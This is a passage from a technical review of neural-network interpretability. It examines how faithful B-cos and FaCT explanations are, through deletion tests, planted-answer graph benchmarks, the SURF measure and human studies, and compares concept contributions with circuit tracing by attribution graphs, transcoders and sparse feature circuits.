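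The table compares the B-cos explanation with the best alternative on the same network and with the best explanation of a conventional BERT. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on many partly masked copies of the text. DecompX follows each token's contribution through the layers of a transformer.

| Test and dataset | B-cos explanation | Best alternative on B-cos BERT | Best on conventional BERT |
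|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, AG News | 64.2 | 58.0 (LIME) | 52.2 (DecompX) |
| Comprehensiveness, IMDB | 75.3 | 70.1 (LIME) | 58.3 (Shapley sampling) |
| Comprehensiveness, HateXplain | 59.7 | 44.9 (Input×Gradient) | 44.9 (DecompX, Shapley sampling) |
| Pointing game, AG News | 87.9 | 79.3 (LIME) | 84.5 (DecompX) |
| Pointing game, IMDB | 70.3 | 60.0 (LIME) | 71.3 (Shapley sampling) |
| Pointing game, HateXplain | 77.6 | 65.0 (Shapley sampling) | 67.2 (Shapley sampling) |

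The B-cos explanations score −1.3, −3.0 and −4.9 on sufficiency, the best results on all three datasets. The negative values mean that the network's confidence rose slightly, on average, when it was given only the highest-ranked tokens. Wang and colleagues describe the B-cos explanations as consistently more faithful than the others. The one exception is the pointing game on film reviews, where Shapley sampling on conventional BERT scores one point higher.

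The comparison with conventional BERT reflects both the quality of the explanation and the behaviour of the model. With attention weights as the explanation, masking the top tokens lowered the probability more in B-cos BERT than in conventional BERT on every dataset (33.5 against 24.4 on AG News), so B-cos BERT may react more strongly to masking. The comparison within B-cos BERT is fairer, and there the lead on comprehensiveness is 5 to 15 points.

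The Shapley sampling result for B-cos BERT looks suspicious. Shapley values average the effects of removing tokens, so accurate ones should do well in a test that removes tokens. On AG News, Shapley sampling scored 44.0 for conventional BERT but only 15.9 for B-cos BERT, far below the attention weights. The estimates may have been too noisy on B-cos BERT, in which case doing better than them is weak evidence for the B-cos explanation. LIME is a more meaningful comparison, and the B-cos explanation does better than LIME on every dataset and measure without needing many masked copies of the input.

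These results partly answer the worry about frozen factors. The network processes each masked text in full, computing new cosines and attention weights, and the tokens with the largest frozen contributions still matter most. So the hand-picked examples in which the map assigns no contribution to an influential input are probably not typical of this model. But an average over many texts could hide such cases. In the hotel example, the token that names the aspect gets no contribution but reverses the score, and a deletion test would penalise the map only slightly if few tokens in a review work like that.

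Masking also creates texts unlike anything in the training data, which may cause part of the fall in probability. Wang and colleagues therefore added the pointing game, which masks nothing. In that test, the B-cos explanation leads by 9 to 13 points within B-cos BERT.

### Graphs with a planted answer

In a graph, researchers can plant the evidence themselves. Groß and colleagues used three datasets for which they know which nodes should matter.

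- In BA-2Motif, each random graph has either a five-node "house" or a five-node ring attached to it, and the class says which.
- In Di-Halo-Benzene, which the researchers built themselves, each molecule contains a benzene ring with two halogen atoms. The nine classes combine three kinds of halogen with three relative positions, and the right answer is the six carbons of the ring plus the two halogens.
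- In MNIST-75sp, the graphs represent handwritten digits, with each node standing for a small patch of the image. The patches that contain ink count as the right answer.

If the right answer has eight nodes, the test compares them with the eight nodes the explanation ranks highest. The Jaccard score is the number of nodes in both sets divided by the number in either. A perfect match scores 1, and seven right nodes out of eight score 7/9, or 0.78.

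| Dataset | B-cos | GSAT | Integrated Gradients | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motif | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Di-Halo-Benzene | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| MNIST-75sp | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.34 |

GSAT is a network that learns to select part of the graph while it learns the task. GNNExplainer searches for the important part after training. The B-cos explanations took about a millisecond per graph, and GNNExplainer's took around 300 milliseconds.

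Groß and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients and GNNExplainer to conventional networks rather than B-cos networks. The table therefore compares combinations of network and method, and doesn't show how much of the lead comes from the B-cos map and how much from a network that learned the motif better. The grid game and the text tests separate these effects by running other methods on the B-cos network.

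The researchers state that these scores measure plausibility, meaning agreement with the expected answer, rather than faithfulness to the network's computation. For example, when the two halogens sit on neighbouring carbons, a network could recognise the arrangement from those four atoms alone. An accurate map would then assign little contribution to the other four carbons, which would lower its score. Conversely, on the digits, a map that copied the brightness of each patch would score a perfect 1 without using the network.

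Their experiment with different values of B also shows that the test scores depend partly on whether a network has learned the expected pattern. At B = 1 their networks are effectively linear. There are no cosines to freeze, so setting a node's features to zero lowers the output by exactly that node's contribution. If the scores measured only how accurately a map describes its network, these maps should do best. But agreement with the planted answer was lowest at B = 1 and rose steadily, by a related measure, to about 95% at B = 2 and nearly 100% at B = 3.

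These tests can still rule out gross failures. On BA-2Motif, only the attached motif distinguishes the classes, and the B-cos network classified every test graph correctly, so it must have used at least some of the motif's nodes. A map that ranked nodes outside the motif highest would therefore have been wrong, and the B-cos maps rarely made this error.

### Deleting FaCT's concepts

FunnyBirds, a 2023 set of synthetic bird images for testing explanations part by part, offers something similar for pictures. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues cite it, but they test FaCT on ordinary photographs, where nobody knows in advance which parts a network relies on. They therefore use a deletion test for the concept contributions.

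They took eight images from each of 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. For every image, they ranked the concepts by their contribution to the top logit, deleted them in that order, and ran the rest of the network on what remained. As the deletions went on, they recorded how far the top logit and the accuracy fell. Measuring accuracy is useful because FaCT's classes share concepts, so a deletion changes all the logits.

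For comparison, the researchers ranked the same concepts by two other measures of importance. Saliency is the gradient of the logit with respect to each concept's activation. Sobol indices are estimates of how much of the variation in the output is due to each concept when the strengths of all the concepts vary at random. In both DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50, ranking by contribution produced the steepest falls in the logit and the accuracy. The gap was largest in the early layers.

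Neither of the methods compared with FaCT's contributions was tested at its best. The estimator for Sobol indices starts from a number of random settings, called designs, and changes one concept at a time in each. CRAFT uses 32 designs, which is practical because it has few concepts per class. FaCT has at least 8,192 concepts in a layer, so Parchami-Araghi and colleagues could use only 4 designs, and even that took more than 32,000 runs of the network per image. Each concept's index is therefore based on four comparisons. The researchers present this as a sign that such methods don't scale to large dictionaries, which is fair, but it also means that the test compares FaCT's contributions with a rough estimate of the Sobol indices.

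Sobol indices also have no sign, so a concept that lowers the logit by 3 gets as high an index as one that raises it by 3. Deleting the first makes the logit go up. Saliency can rank a concept highly because its gradient is large, even if the concept isn't active in the image, and deleting an inactive concept does nothing. Because at most a few hundred of the thousands of concepts are active in a late layer, a ranking by gradient could waste many deletions.

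A harder test would compare FaCT's contributions with the gradient times the activation, which has a sign, is zero for inactive concepts, and needs only one backward pass. It would differ from FaCT's contributions only in letting the cosines and other frozen factors vary, so the comparison would show whether freezing them helps or hurts the ranking.

### The concepts that are always on

In the early layers, accuracy dropped sharply after only a few deletions. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues traced the drop to the few concepts that are active in every image and probably serve as the bias term that the network lacks.

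The sharp drop shows that the contributions correctly picked out the concepts whose removal did the most damage, and the researchers count this as a success. But we can learn little from it about how the network tells a school bus from a fire engine. Suppose a layer's activations are (10, 11) for buses and (11, 10) for fire engines. A dictionary could store the common part, (10, 10), as one concept and the differences, (0, 1) and (1, 0), as two others. Deleting the common concept, by far the largest, leaves the later layers with vectors about a fifteenth of their usual length, pointing in directions that did not occur in training. The network may well fail on such vectors even though the part that separates the classes is intact.

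The researchers therefore repeated the test at the early layers of both networks with the always-on concepts protected from deletion. The sharp drop disappeared, and the contributions still gave steeper curves than Saliency and Sobol indices. The rerun is better evidence than the original test because it deletes only concepts that appear in some images and not others.

### What a steep curve supports

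A deletion curve depends only on the order of the deletions. Cubing every positive contribution would change neither the order nor the curve. A steep curve therefore supports the claim that FaCT ranks the concepts well, but not the claim that deleting a concept which contributes 4.3% of the logit lowers the logit by 4.3%.

The last unit of network Q, which returns 3.405, shows that a good ranking can come with wrong amounts. The table gives the result of deleting each of the unit's two inputs separately.

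| Deleted value | Contribution | Actual fall in output | Excess over contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 2.179 | 2.505 | 15% |
| 1.8 | 1.226 | 1.805 | 47% |

The contributions put the two values in the right order, and deleting the larger one first gives the steepest possible curve. But each contribution is smaller than the fall in output when its value is deleted, and by a different proportion, because each deletion also changes the cosine. The two falls add up to 4.31, which is more than the whole output.

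One could test the stated contributions by deleting concepts one at a time and plotting each fall in the logit against the contribution stated for that concept. If the points lay close to the diagonal, a user could read 4.3% as a prediction of the fall. If they lay on some other curve, the ranking would still be useful, and a user could learn from the curve how to correct the numbers.

Deleting a concept also doesn't remove the thing it responds to from the image. With the wheel concept set to zero, the wheel pixels can still contribute to the logit through other concepts, such as those for dark surfaces or curves. The test measures how the later layers use one part of the layer's output, so it doesn't predict how the classifier would score a bus without wheels.

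### Measuring faithfulness without deletion

Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026), give two reasons for rejecting all deletion tests for concepts. First, nobody knows how to delete a concept cleanly, since setting it to zero may leave traces of it or disturb other concepts. Second, the altered activations may be unlike any that real inputs produce, so the network's response to them may have little to do with how it normally works.

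The second objection applies fully to the always-on concepts, which are never zero on a real image, so deleting them gives the later layers inputs that real images never produce. The objection is weaker for FaCT's other concepts, because an SAE sets nearly all its concepts to zero at any one position. The later layers often receive vectors without "wheel", for example, though the vectors become less typical as the test deletes dozens of concepts from the same image. Replacing a concept's activation with values from other images would be safer than setting it to zero, but it requires many more runs.

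Kumar and Ahuja propose a measure called SURF to test whether a person could recover the network's outputs from the explanation by simple arithmetic. For each class, SURF multiplies every concept's activation by the importance the explanation gives it and adds up the products. It compares these predicted logits with the network's actual logits for all classes, not only the winning one. It reports the average error in the logits, and an error in the class probabilities that runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

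To check SURF itself, the researchers tested it on explanations whose quality they knew. They used the network's own final weights as a perfect explanation, then randomised the importances, and then the concepts as well. SURF's probability error was 0 for the perfect explanation and rose to 0.862 and then 0.883, as it should. Two earlier measures failed the test. One still gave a perfect score with random importances, because it doesn't use them. A version of the other matched the network's top class on 9% of images for the perfect explanation and on 98% for the fully random one.

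Kumar and Ahuja then scored seven methods that extract concepts from a trained network. On photographs of objects in 101 categories, an SAE did best, with a probability error of 0.195. CRAFT had an error of 0.878, even though its predictions matched the network's top class on 90.6% of the images. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. They attribute this partly to learning concepts separately for each class, because those concepts describe images of other classes badly. FaCT's shared dictionary avoids that particular problem.

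SURF currently covers only the final linear layer of a network, so it doesn't apply to FaCT. Kumar and Ahuja leave intermediate layers to future work. They also say that models with built-in explanations need no faithfulness check, and FaCT is such a model. If SURF used FaCT's own weights for each image, the error would be zero, as it would be for any other bias-free dictionary. There is therefore no need to check whether FaCT's explanation reproduces the output, but this doesn't show that the concepts are meaningful or that removing one would have the effect its contribution suggests.

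SURF uses one importance per class for each concept, the same for every image, whereas FaCT's weights change with the image. Suppose the wheel concept has an activation of 1 in two photographs, but its weight for "school bus" is 2 in the first and 0.5 in the second. A single importance of 1.25 would be wrong by 0.75 both times. Applying SURF to FaCT with fixed importances would measure how far a general statement such as "wheels count for school bus" holds across images, which exact contributions for single images don't show.

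One could also use the probability error to compare FaCT with the B-cos network it came from. Accuracy depends only on the top class, so the rest of the output can differ much more than FaCT's small loss of accuracy suggests. In Kumar and Ahuja's benchmark, a method called ICE agreed with its network's top class on 98.9% of images but had a probability error of 0.628.

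## What studies with people show

Kumar and Ahuja's SURF calculates how well a person could recover a network's outputs from an explanation, without testing any people. Studies with people differ in what they measure. Someone who looks at ten photographs of wheels may find the concept they share clear but be unable to predict whether the network will label a new photograph "school bus" or "fire engine". Someone who predicts the labels well may still not know how the network computes them. In the studies of FaCT and B-cos BERT, people judged how clear the explanations were. The evidence on prediction comes from studies of other networks.

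### Ratings of FaCT's concepts

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues drew 100 early-layer and 100 late-layer concepts at random from FaCT versions of DenseNet-121, and 30 B-cos channels from each depth. For each concept and channel, they made a sheet with the ten images that activated it most and an input map for each image. For each concept, they made a second sheet with the same images but no maps. They divided the resulting 460 sheets among ten groups of participants, 46 sheets to a group. Thirty-eight volunteers completed the anonymous survey, rating how "interpretable and consistent" they found each sheet from 1 (least) to 5 (most). Nobody saw the same concept both with and without maps.

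The participants rated FaCT's concepts far above the channels at both depths. This agrees with the gap between concepts and channels in the C² score.

The survey didn't ask participants to name the concepts, though. Two people could both give a sheet of bicycle wheels a 5 even if one thought the concept was "wheel" and the other thought it was "bicycle". They would disagree about whether a photograph of a car should activate it. The sheets also showed only the ten images that activated each concept most strongly, so the ratings don't cover weaker activations.

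### What the maps added

Adding input maps raised the ratings on average, by about 0.5 points for early-layer concepts. This figure probably doesn't cover all 100 early concepts, because the paper's chart of the comparison includes only concepts that averaged 2.5 or less without maps, and the text doesn't mention a wider set.

If the 0.5 comes from that subset, some of it may be due to chance. Each sheet went to one group, so only about four people rated it. Suppose most people would give a concept a 3, with or without maps. If the four who see it without maps happen to give it 2, 2, 3 and 3, it averages 2.5 and enters the subset. The group that sees it with maps then gives it a typical 3, and the maps appear to have added 0.5. A similar concept that gets 3, 3, 4 and 4 without maps averages 3.5 and stays out of the subset, so it can't offset the error. Averaging over all 100 concepts would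 remove this bias.

Chance is unlikely to explain all of the increase in ratings. The rating of an early concept for backgrounds rose by 3 points, and the rating of another for upward-facing curves rose by 2.5. These were among the four largest increases, but increases this big are unlikely to come from a few strict raters. The gain was also larger in early layers than in late ones, which makes sense. If an early concept responds to plain backgrounds, its top images may show ten different animals, and a viewer without maps will look at the animals. A viewer needs less help with a late concept whose top images all show babies' faces.

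A higher rating is also an imperfect measure of what a map contributes. The survey's introduction showed images that seemed to share the colour black, but their maps highlighted only part of the black areas, so black could not be the concept. A participant who noticed this would lower the rating, even though the maps had helped them correct a mistake. Maps matter most for concepts that seem clear until someone sees the maps, and a comparison limited to low-rated concepts leaves these concepts out.

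### Agreement with the C² score

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also used the ratings to check C², which measures how similar the highlighted parts of a concept's top images are according to DINOv2. For each participant, they calculated the Spearman rank correlation between that person's ratings of the late-layer concepts and the concepts' C² scores. This correlation is 1 when both put the concepts in the same order and about 0 when the two orders are unrelated. It was positive for all 38 participants, above 0.4 ("moderate") for 33 of them, and above 0.7 ("strong") for 20.

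On average, each participant saw 20 sheets of late-layer concepts. With 20 items, two unrelated rankings reach a correlation of 0.4 about one time in 25, so moderate agreement from one person would be weak evidence. Positive agreement from all 38 is much harder to attribute to chance, even though the members of a group rated the same sheets.

Some agreement was to be expected, because the survey asked about consistency, which C² is meant to measure. The check also covers only late layers, and many colours and textures occur in early ones, so doubt remains about how C² scores them. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues say that a study designed for the purpose, such as one asking people to rank concepts directly, could reveal more.

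### Ratings of token maps

Wang and colleagues asked people to judge contribution maps alone, without concepts, for text. They selected 50 short texts on which B-cos BERT and conventional BERT predicted the same label, 25 from the hate-speech data and 25 from the news data. Five students of computer science or computational linguistics rated four explanations for each text, in random order. One was the B-cos map, and the others came from three strong methods applied to conventional BERT.

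The raters gave each explanation two scores from 1 to 5. "Human interpretability" measured how easily they could understand the model's reasoning from the explanation, and "human agreement" measured how closely the explanation matched the reasoning a person would use. The B-cos maps scored higher on both. The differences were statistically significant at a threshold of 0.0083, the usual 0.05 divided by six to allow for six comparisons.

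The raters in this study preferred the B-cos maps, but they could not check whether the maps described the model correctly. The instructions reserved the top interpretability score for maps "highlighting only the most relevant words". Since the raters didn't know which words the model had relied on, they had to judge relevance for themselves. A map that highlights a few sensible words will score well whether or not the model used those words.

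Other results in the same paper show that a sparser map can be a worse guide to the model. When Wang and colleagues raised B from 1.5 to 2.5 on the hate-speech data, the maps concentrated on fewer tokens. The maps' score on comprehensiveness, a deletion test that masks the highest-ranked tokens, fell from 59.6 to 27.1, and the model's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 73.6%. The raters didn't see maps at B = 2.5, so we don't know whether they would have preferred those maps.

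The agreement score has a different problem, because a map that accurately shows a bad reason should score low. One text in the hate-speech data said that America is so racist that people there think Asians are smarter than "blacks and hispanics". The correct label was "not toxic", but B-cos BERT predicted "toxic" with 93% confidence, and its map attributed the prediction mostly to the word "blacks". When the researchers replaced that word with "whites", the confidence fell to 9%. Few people would accept the word alone as a reason to call the text toxic, so most should rate the map low for agreement, even though this is the kind of map a developer most needs to see.

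### Predicting a network's output from maps

In an older study, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) directly tested how well people could predict a network's output. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the results of 723 after screening. Each person worked on one task with two classes. Participants studied five images with the network's predictions and, in most conditions, a heat map for each image. They then predicted the network's output on seven new images without maps, and repeated this cycle twice with new images.

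Hiding the maps during the test is especially important when the contributions add up exactly to the logits. If people could see the contributions to both logits, they could add up each set and pick the larger total. They would always predict the network's choice correctly, without learning anything that would help with the next image.

The first task used a classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a network sorted leaves from two plant families that laypeople can't easily tell apart. The third used a ResNet-50 that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table gives people's accuracy with each kind of map, divided by the accuracy of people who saw no maps. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement.

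| Map seen during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Input×Gradient | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

On the first task, people who had seen GradCAM maps predicted 84.1% of the outputs correctly in the last round, compared with 62.9% for people who had seen none. No method helped on the foxes.

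Input×Gradient, the closest of these methods to a B-cos map, did not help significantly on any task. Its contributions also add up to the output, apart from the biases, so exact addition is not enough to make a map useful for prediction. B-cos maps are much easier to read and might do better, especially on the first task, where a clear map of the snow would reveal the shortcut.

Good results on deletion tests don't guarantee that a method is useful to people. Colin and colleagues compared each method's usefulness with its score on a deletion test and found a weak relation that was, if anything, negative. Some of the methods that did best on deletion were among the least useful. With only six methods and three tasks, the study doesn't prove that faithfulness makes explanations less useful, but it does show that deletion results for B-cos maps can't replace a study with people.

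Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed on the fox task because they show which regions the network uses but not which features it detects there. If a map highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, the viewer still doesn't know whether the network responds to their size, shape or colour. As evidence, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The maps helped less when the regions were more alike, and the fox regions were highly similar with every method. But the fox task also differs from the others in other ways, so similarity may not be the cause.

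### Whether concepts do better

If the missing information is what the network finds, concepts should supply it. A FaCT concept for large ears that contributed to "kit fox" but not to "red fox" would tell the viewer what to look for. But in an earlier experiment that Colin and colleagues mention, people were no better at identifying the features that had biased a classifier when given concepts or counterfactual explanations (altered images that change the prediction) than when given no explanation. The experiment used synthetic images, so the researchers knew which features had caused the bias.

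Newer results on text are more encouraging. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) asked people to predict a model's output on beer reviews and news articles, the two tasks on which people without explanations had done worst. With concepts from the paper's own method, they were right 98.3% of the time on beer and 86.7% on news, significantly more often than without explanations. With an older concept method, they were right 83.3% and 78.3% of the time. But these participants used the explanations while predicting. If a review's explanation lists a concept for pleasant smells, a reader can guess a good rating for aroma without knowing how the model would treat the next review.

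*INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into two steps. A user must first predict which concepts the input will activate, then predict the output from those activations. Ratings of FaCT's concepts don't test either step.

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the first. In its study, 58 people saw new images with one concept highlighted and chose which of five concepts from the same class it matched. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. People were right 72.1% of the time with concepts from ConEx, the paper's own method, 58.5% with ACE and 34.3% with MCD, two earlier methods. People also found 62.3% of MCD's concepts recognisable and 49.5% of ACE's, a difference that could be due to chance, even though they matched ACE's concepts much more accurately. Whether people find a concept recognisable is therefore a poor guide to whether they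 can pick it out in a new image.

Researchers have also tried replacing the participants with language models, which is cheaper. *ConSim* (2025) asks a language model to predict a classifier's outputs using concept explanations. But a capable model can often classify a news article by itself and so guess the classifier's output without using the explanation. *ConSim* therefore includes tests with anonymised information, meant to force the model to rely on the explanation. A replication and extension, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), warns that language models can still bypass the explanation.

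FaCT would suit a study that directly compares how well maps and concepts help people, because both come from the same network. One group could study input maps for the logits, another the concepts with their top images, a third both, and a fourth only the predictions. All four groups would then predict the network's outputs for new images shown without explanations. The pair of foxes would be a good first test, since maps alone failed there.

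Even perfect predictions of a network's outputs would not show how the network computes them. The earlier two-unit network and the single linear unit both always return their first input, so no number of correct predictions could distinguish them. Similarly, people who worked out that the husky classifier relies on snow could predict most of its mistakes without knowing whether it has a single snow detector or separate detectors for white areas and smooth textures. To find out, someone would have to change the units inside the network and run it again.

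## How concept contributions compare with circuit analysis

Researchers who study circuits try to find the internal features that carry out a computation and the connections between them. To do this, they routinely change units inside a network and run it again. FaCT's link from curves to wheels in the school-bus trace resembles a small part of a circuit because it has two named concepts and a number for the connection, but these aren't enough to establish that it is one.

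### What a circuit claim requires

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) note in *Circuit Tracing* that researchers use "circuit" to mean many things. In the original definition, which they credit to Olah and colleagues, a circuit is a part of a network whose nodes are directions in activation space and whose edges are the weights between them. Later papers often apply the word to any group of components whose connection strengths come from an attribution or an intervention. Ameisen and colleagues want interpretable units joined by interpretable connections that hold for every input, but they say their own method falls short because its connections hold for only one prompt.

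For an image classifier, the claim might be that curves activate wheels and that wheels raise the score for "school bus". It needs four kinds of support:

- features that people can name, with names that also fit new images
- connections between particular features, each with a sign and a strength
- evidence that the connections hold across many inputs
- interventions that change the network's behaviour as the connections predict.

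A concept contribution computed on one photograph gives the sign and strength of a connection. It can't show whether the connection exists in other photographs, or how deleting the curve concept would affect the wheel concept.

### How to build an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of the features that led a language model to its next token on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues built such graphs for a small 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, now an old model. A transformer alternates attention layers with MLP layers, which process each token separately. Each layer adds its output to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Building the graph takes six steps.

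1. **Replace the MLP layers.** The researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, a wide network that imitates the MLP layers using a few active features at a time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token.
2. **Correct and freeze.** For the chosen prompt, they add back whatever the transcoder got wrong at each layer. They also hold the attention weights and the normalisation scales at the values they took on that prompt. The outputs then match the original model's exactly.
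3. **Compute the edges.** The edge from one feature to another is the activation of the earlier feature times the linear weight between the two. The edges into a feature add up to its value before the threshold that decides whether it is active.
4. **Keep the errors.** The corrections from step 2 become "error nodes". They have edges to later features but none coming in, because nobody knows what produced them.
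5. **Prune.** The full graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers keep only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output.
6. **Intervene.** They change features in the original model and check whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

The pruning step measures influence by taking the absolute value of every edge, scaling the edges into each node so that they sum to one, and adding up the strengths of all paths to the output. Opposing paths through different features therefore both count, so a feature whose effects cancel can stay in the graph. In an end-to-end map, by contrast, a pixel that acts through two opposing neurons can end up with a contribution of zero. With the default settings, pruning removes about nine nodes in ten and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%.

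In one example, the small model completed the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for the word "Digital" lead to features for outputting D, and these lead to features for outputting "DAG". The paths from "Analytics" and "Group" are similar. Several features usually have the same role (for example, three respond to "digital" in different contexts), so the researchers group them by hand. When they reversed the sign of the features for each word, the features for outputting its initial became weaker, as expected from the graph.

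Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe replications and extensions of the method by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI. The open-source package *circuit-tracer*, available on PyPI, computes the graphs for models that already have transcoders and lets users set features to any value.

### What both methods freeze

Step 2 is the same kind of operation as forming W(x) in a B-cos network. Both fix input-dependent quantities at the values they had for a given input, which gives a linear calculation whose parts add up exactly. Both therefore explain one input at a time.

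Neither method explains how the model selects which parts of the input to use. Ameisen and colleagues tried the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completed with "Sally". The graph had edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but didn't show why the model attended to that word. In simpler models, this happens because the earlier "Sally" follows "Aunt", which matches the last word of the prompt. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model had marked option B as correct, but not how it had identified 1945 as the right year. The researchers say that in many such cases the frozen attention makes their graphs "essentially useless". The same problem arose in the hotel review, where the word "room" determined which adjective counted but received no contribution.

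Attention scores can be explained separately. Before the softmax, the score between two tokens is the dot product of a query and a key, each of which is a linear function of its token's features. The score is therefore a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j m_ij.

Here a_i is the activation of feature i at the attending token, b_j is the activation of feature j at the token it attends to, and m_ij is a number fixed by the trained weights. In the hotel review, if a feature for rooms had an activation of 2, a feature for cleanliness had an activation of 1.5, and their m_ij were 1, their term would add 3 to the score. Replacing "room" with "staff" would remove that term. Ameisen and colleagues note that the number of pairs is a drawback. With 100 active features at each token, each attention head has 10,000 terms for every pair of tokens.

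Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention patterns through interactions between features and add this information to attribution graphs. Other work looks for a few important directions instead of listing every pair of features. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, identify low-dimensional features that a model writes into some tokens and reads from others when computing attention. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* splits the space that queries and keys share into a few interpretable parts, and attributes high attention scores to features that align within them.

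The same approach should work for FaCT's vision transformers. B-cos vision transformers compute queries and keys as ordinary linear functions, so one could split the attention scores in the layer after an SAE into contributions from pairs of concepts. This would show which concepts made one part of an image attend to another, something neither the input map nor the concept contributions can show.

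The B-cos map freezes every unit's cosine in the remaining layers, whereas an attribution graph doesn't need to freeze anything inside an MLP layer, because the transcoder has replaced that layer. The strength of some of the graph's connections therefore doesn't depend on the prompt.

### Connections that can be read from the weights

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain why this matters. An experiment on one sentence might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature, but not whether English surnames would activate it too or whether Polish surnames always do. More experiments would answer these questions only for the inputs tried, whereas a connection that is the same for every input would answer them more generally.

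In a model with transcoders, the contribution of feature i to a later feature j at the same token is

z_i × (d_i · e_j),

where z_i is the activation of the earlier feature, d_i is the direction it adds to the residual stream, and e_j is the direction the later feature responds to. Only z_i depends on the input. If the dot product is 0.5, an activation of 2 contributes 1 and an activation of 4 contributes 2, on any text. Contributions through attention also depend on the attention weights, so they don't have this simple form.

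The fixed part can be used to describe a feature without example texts. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied a feature's encoder direction by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary of GPT-2 small. For one feature, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". They concluded that the feature generally responds to Polish surnames. The list suggests a somewhat wider category, since "oglu" is a Turkish ending and "chenko" a Ukrainian one.

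SAEs don't provide such a number. An SAE rewrites the vectors before and after a layer but leaves the layer itself as it was, so the strength of a connection across an MLP layer depends on what its neurons are doing on that input. FaCT uses SAEs, and its links have the same limitation. Suppose there is one B-cos layer between an early concept k and a late concept j. At a single position, the contribution of k to j is

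z_k × Σ_i c_i g_i.

The sum is over the units of the B-cos layer, where g_i is the fixed weight from k to j through unit i, and c_i is that unit's cosine factor on this image. If two units have fixed weights of +1 and −1, cosine factors of 0.9 and 0.3 give a connection of +0.6, while factors of 0.3 and 0.9 on another image give −0.6. A curve can therefore count towards a wheel in one photograph and against it in another.

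The cosine factors are never negative, so if every g_i is positive, the frozen contribution can't be negative on any image. But in a layer with hundreds of units, the fixed weights will usually have both signs. FaCT's link between curves and wheels also passes through more than one layer.

Ameisen and colleagues have not obtained a general circuit diagram from fixed weights either. All the features in their transcoder share the residual stream, so two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them, which they call interference. For example, a feature for naming games had strong connections to many unrelated features. Weighting each connection by how often its two features were active together made the list much easier to interpret. However, this weighting depends heavily on the data and can miss inhibition, since a feature that reliably suppresses another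 is rarely active alongside it. They had more success with two-digit addition, where they could run all 10,000 problems and restrict the analysis to features active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections made sense.

FaCT could similarly average the curve's contribution over all photographs in which the wheel concept is active, which would show whether the link is typical. But an average near zero could mean that the link is always weak or that its sign varies, so the spread matters too.

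### What the interventions tested

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, give a clear example of causal tests, though on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They used SAEs to study how the model chooses between verbs such as "is" and "are", with paired inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". They define a feature's effect as how much the preference for one verb changes when the model runs on one text with that feature set to its value on the other.

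Running the model once for every feature would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimate each feature's effect by multiplying the gradient by the change in the feature. Unlike FaCT's contributions, this estimate lets the frozen factors vary. Neither method is always more accurate. In the last unit of network Q, deleting the value 3.2 lowers the output by 2.505, and the frozen contribution (2.179) is closer to this than the gradient estimate (1.772). Deleting the value 1.8 lowers the output by 1.805, and here the gradient estimate (1.633) is closer than the frozen contribution (1.226). Averaging the gradient over many points as one value moves to zero, then multiplying by the change, would give the actual fall. Marks and colleagues average over ten points because the simple estimate was too low in the earliest layers.

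They then tested whole circuits. For a circuit C, they set everything outside it to its average value and measured

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m(C) is the average verb preference with only the circuit intact, m(M) is that of the full model, and m(∅) is that of the model with everything set to its average. If the full model scores 5, the fully averaged model 1 and the circuit 4, the faithfulness is 0.75. They used new sentences for this test and left out the first layers, which mostly handle specific words. Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, whereas explaining half of it with neurons took about 1,500. They also ran the reverse test and found that removing a few nodes from the model was enough to eliminate its performance.

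A circuit small enough to label by hand may explain much less. One such circuit, for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21. It gives a plausible account of how the model carries the subject's grammatical number past the intervening clause, but most of the model's performance comes from outside the circuit.

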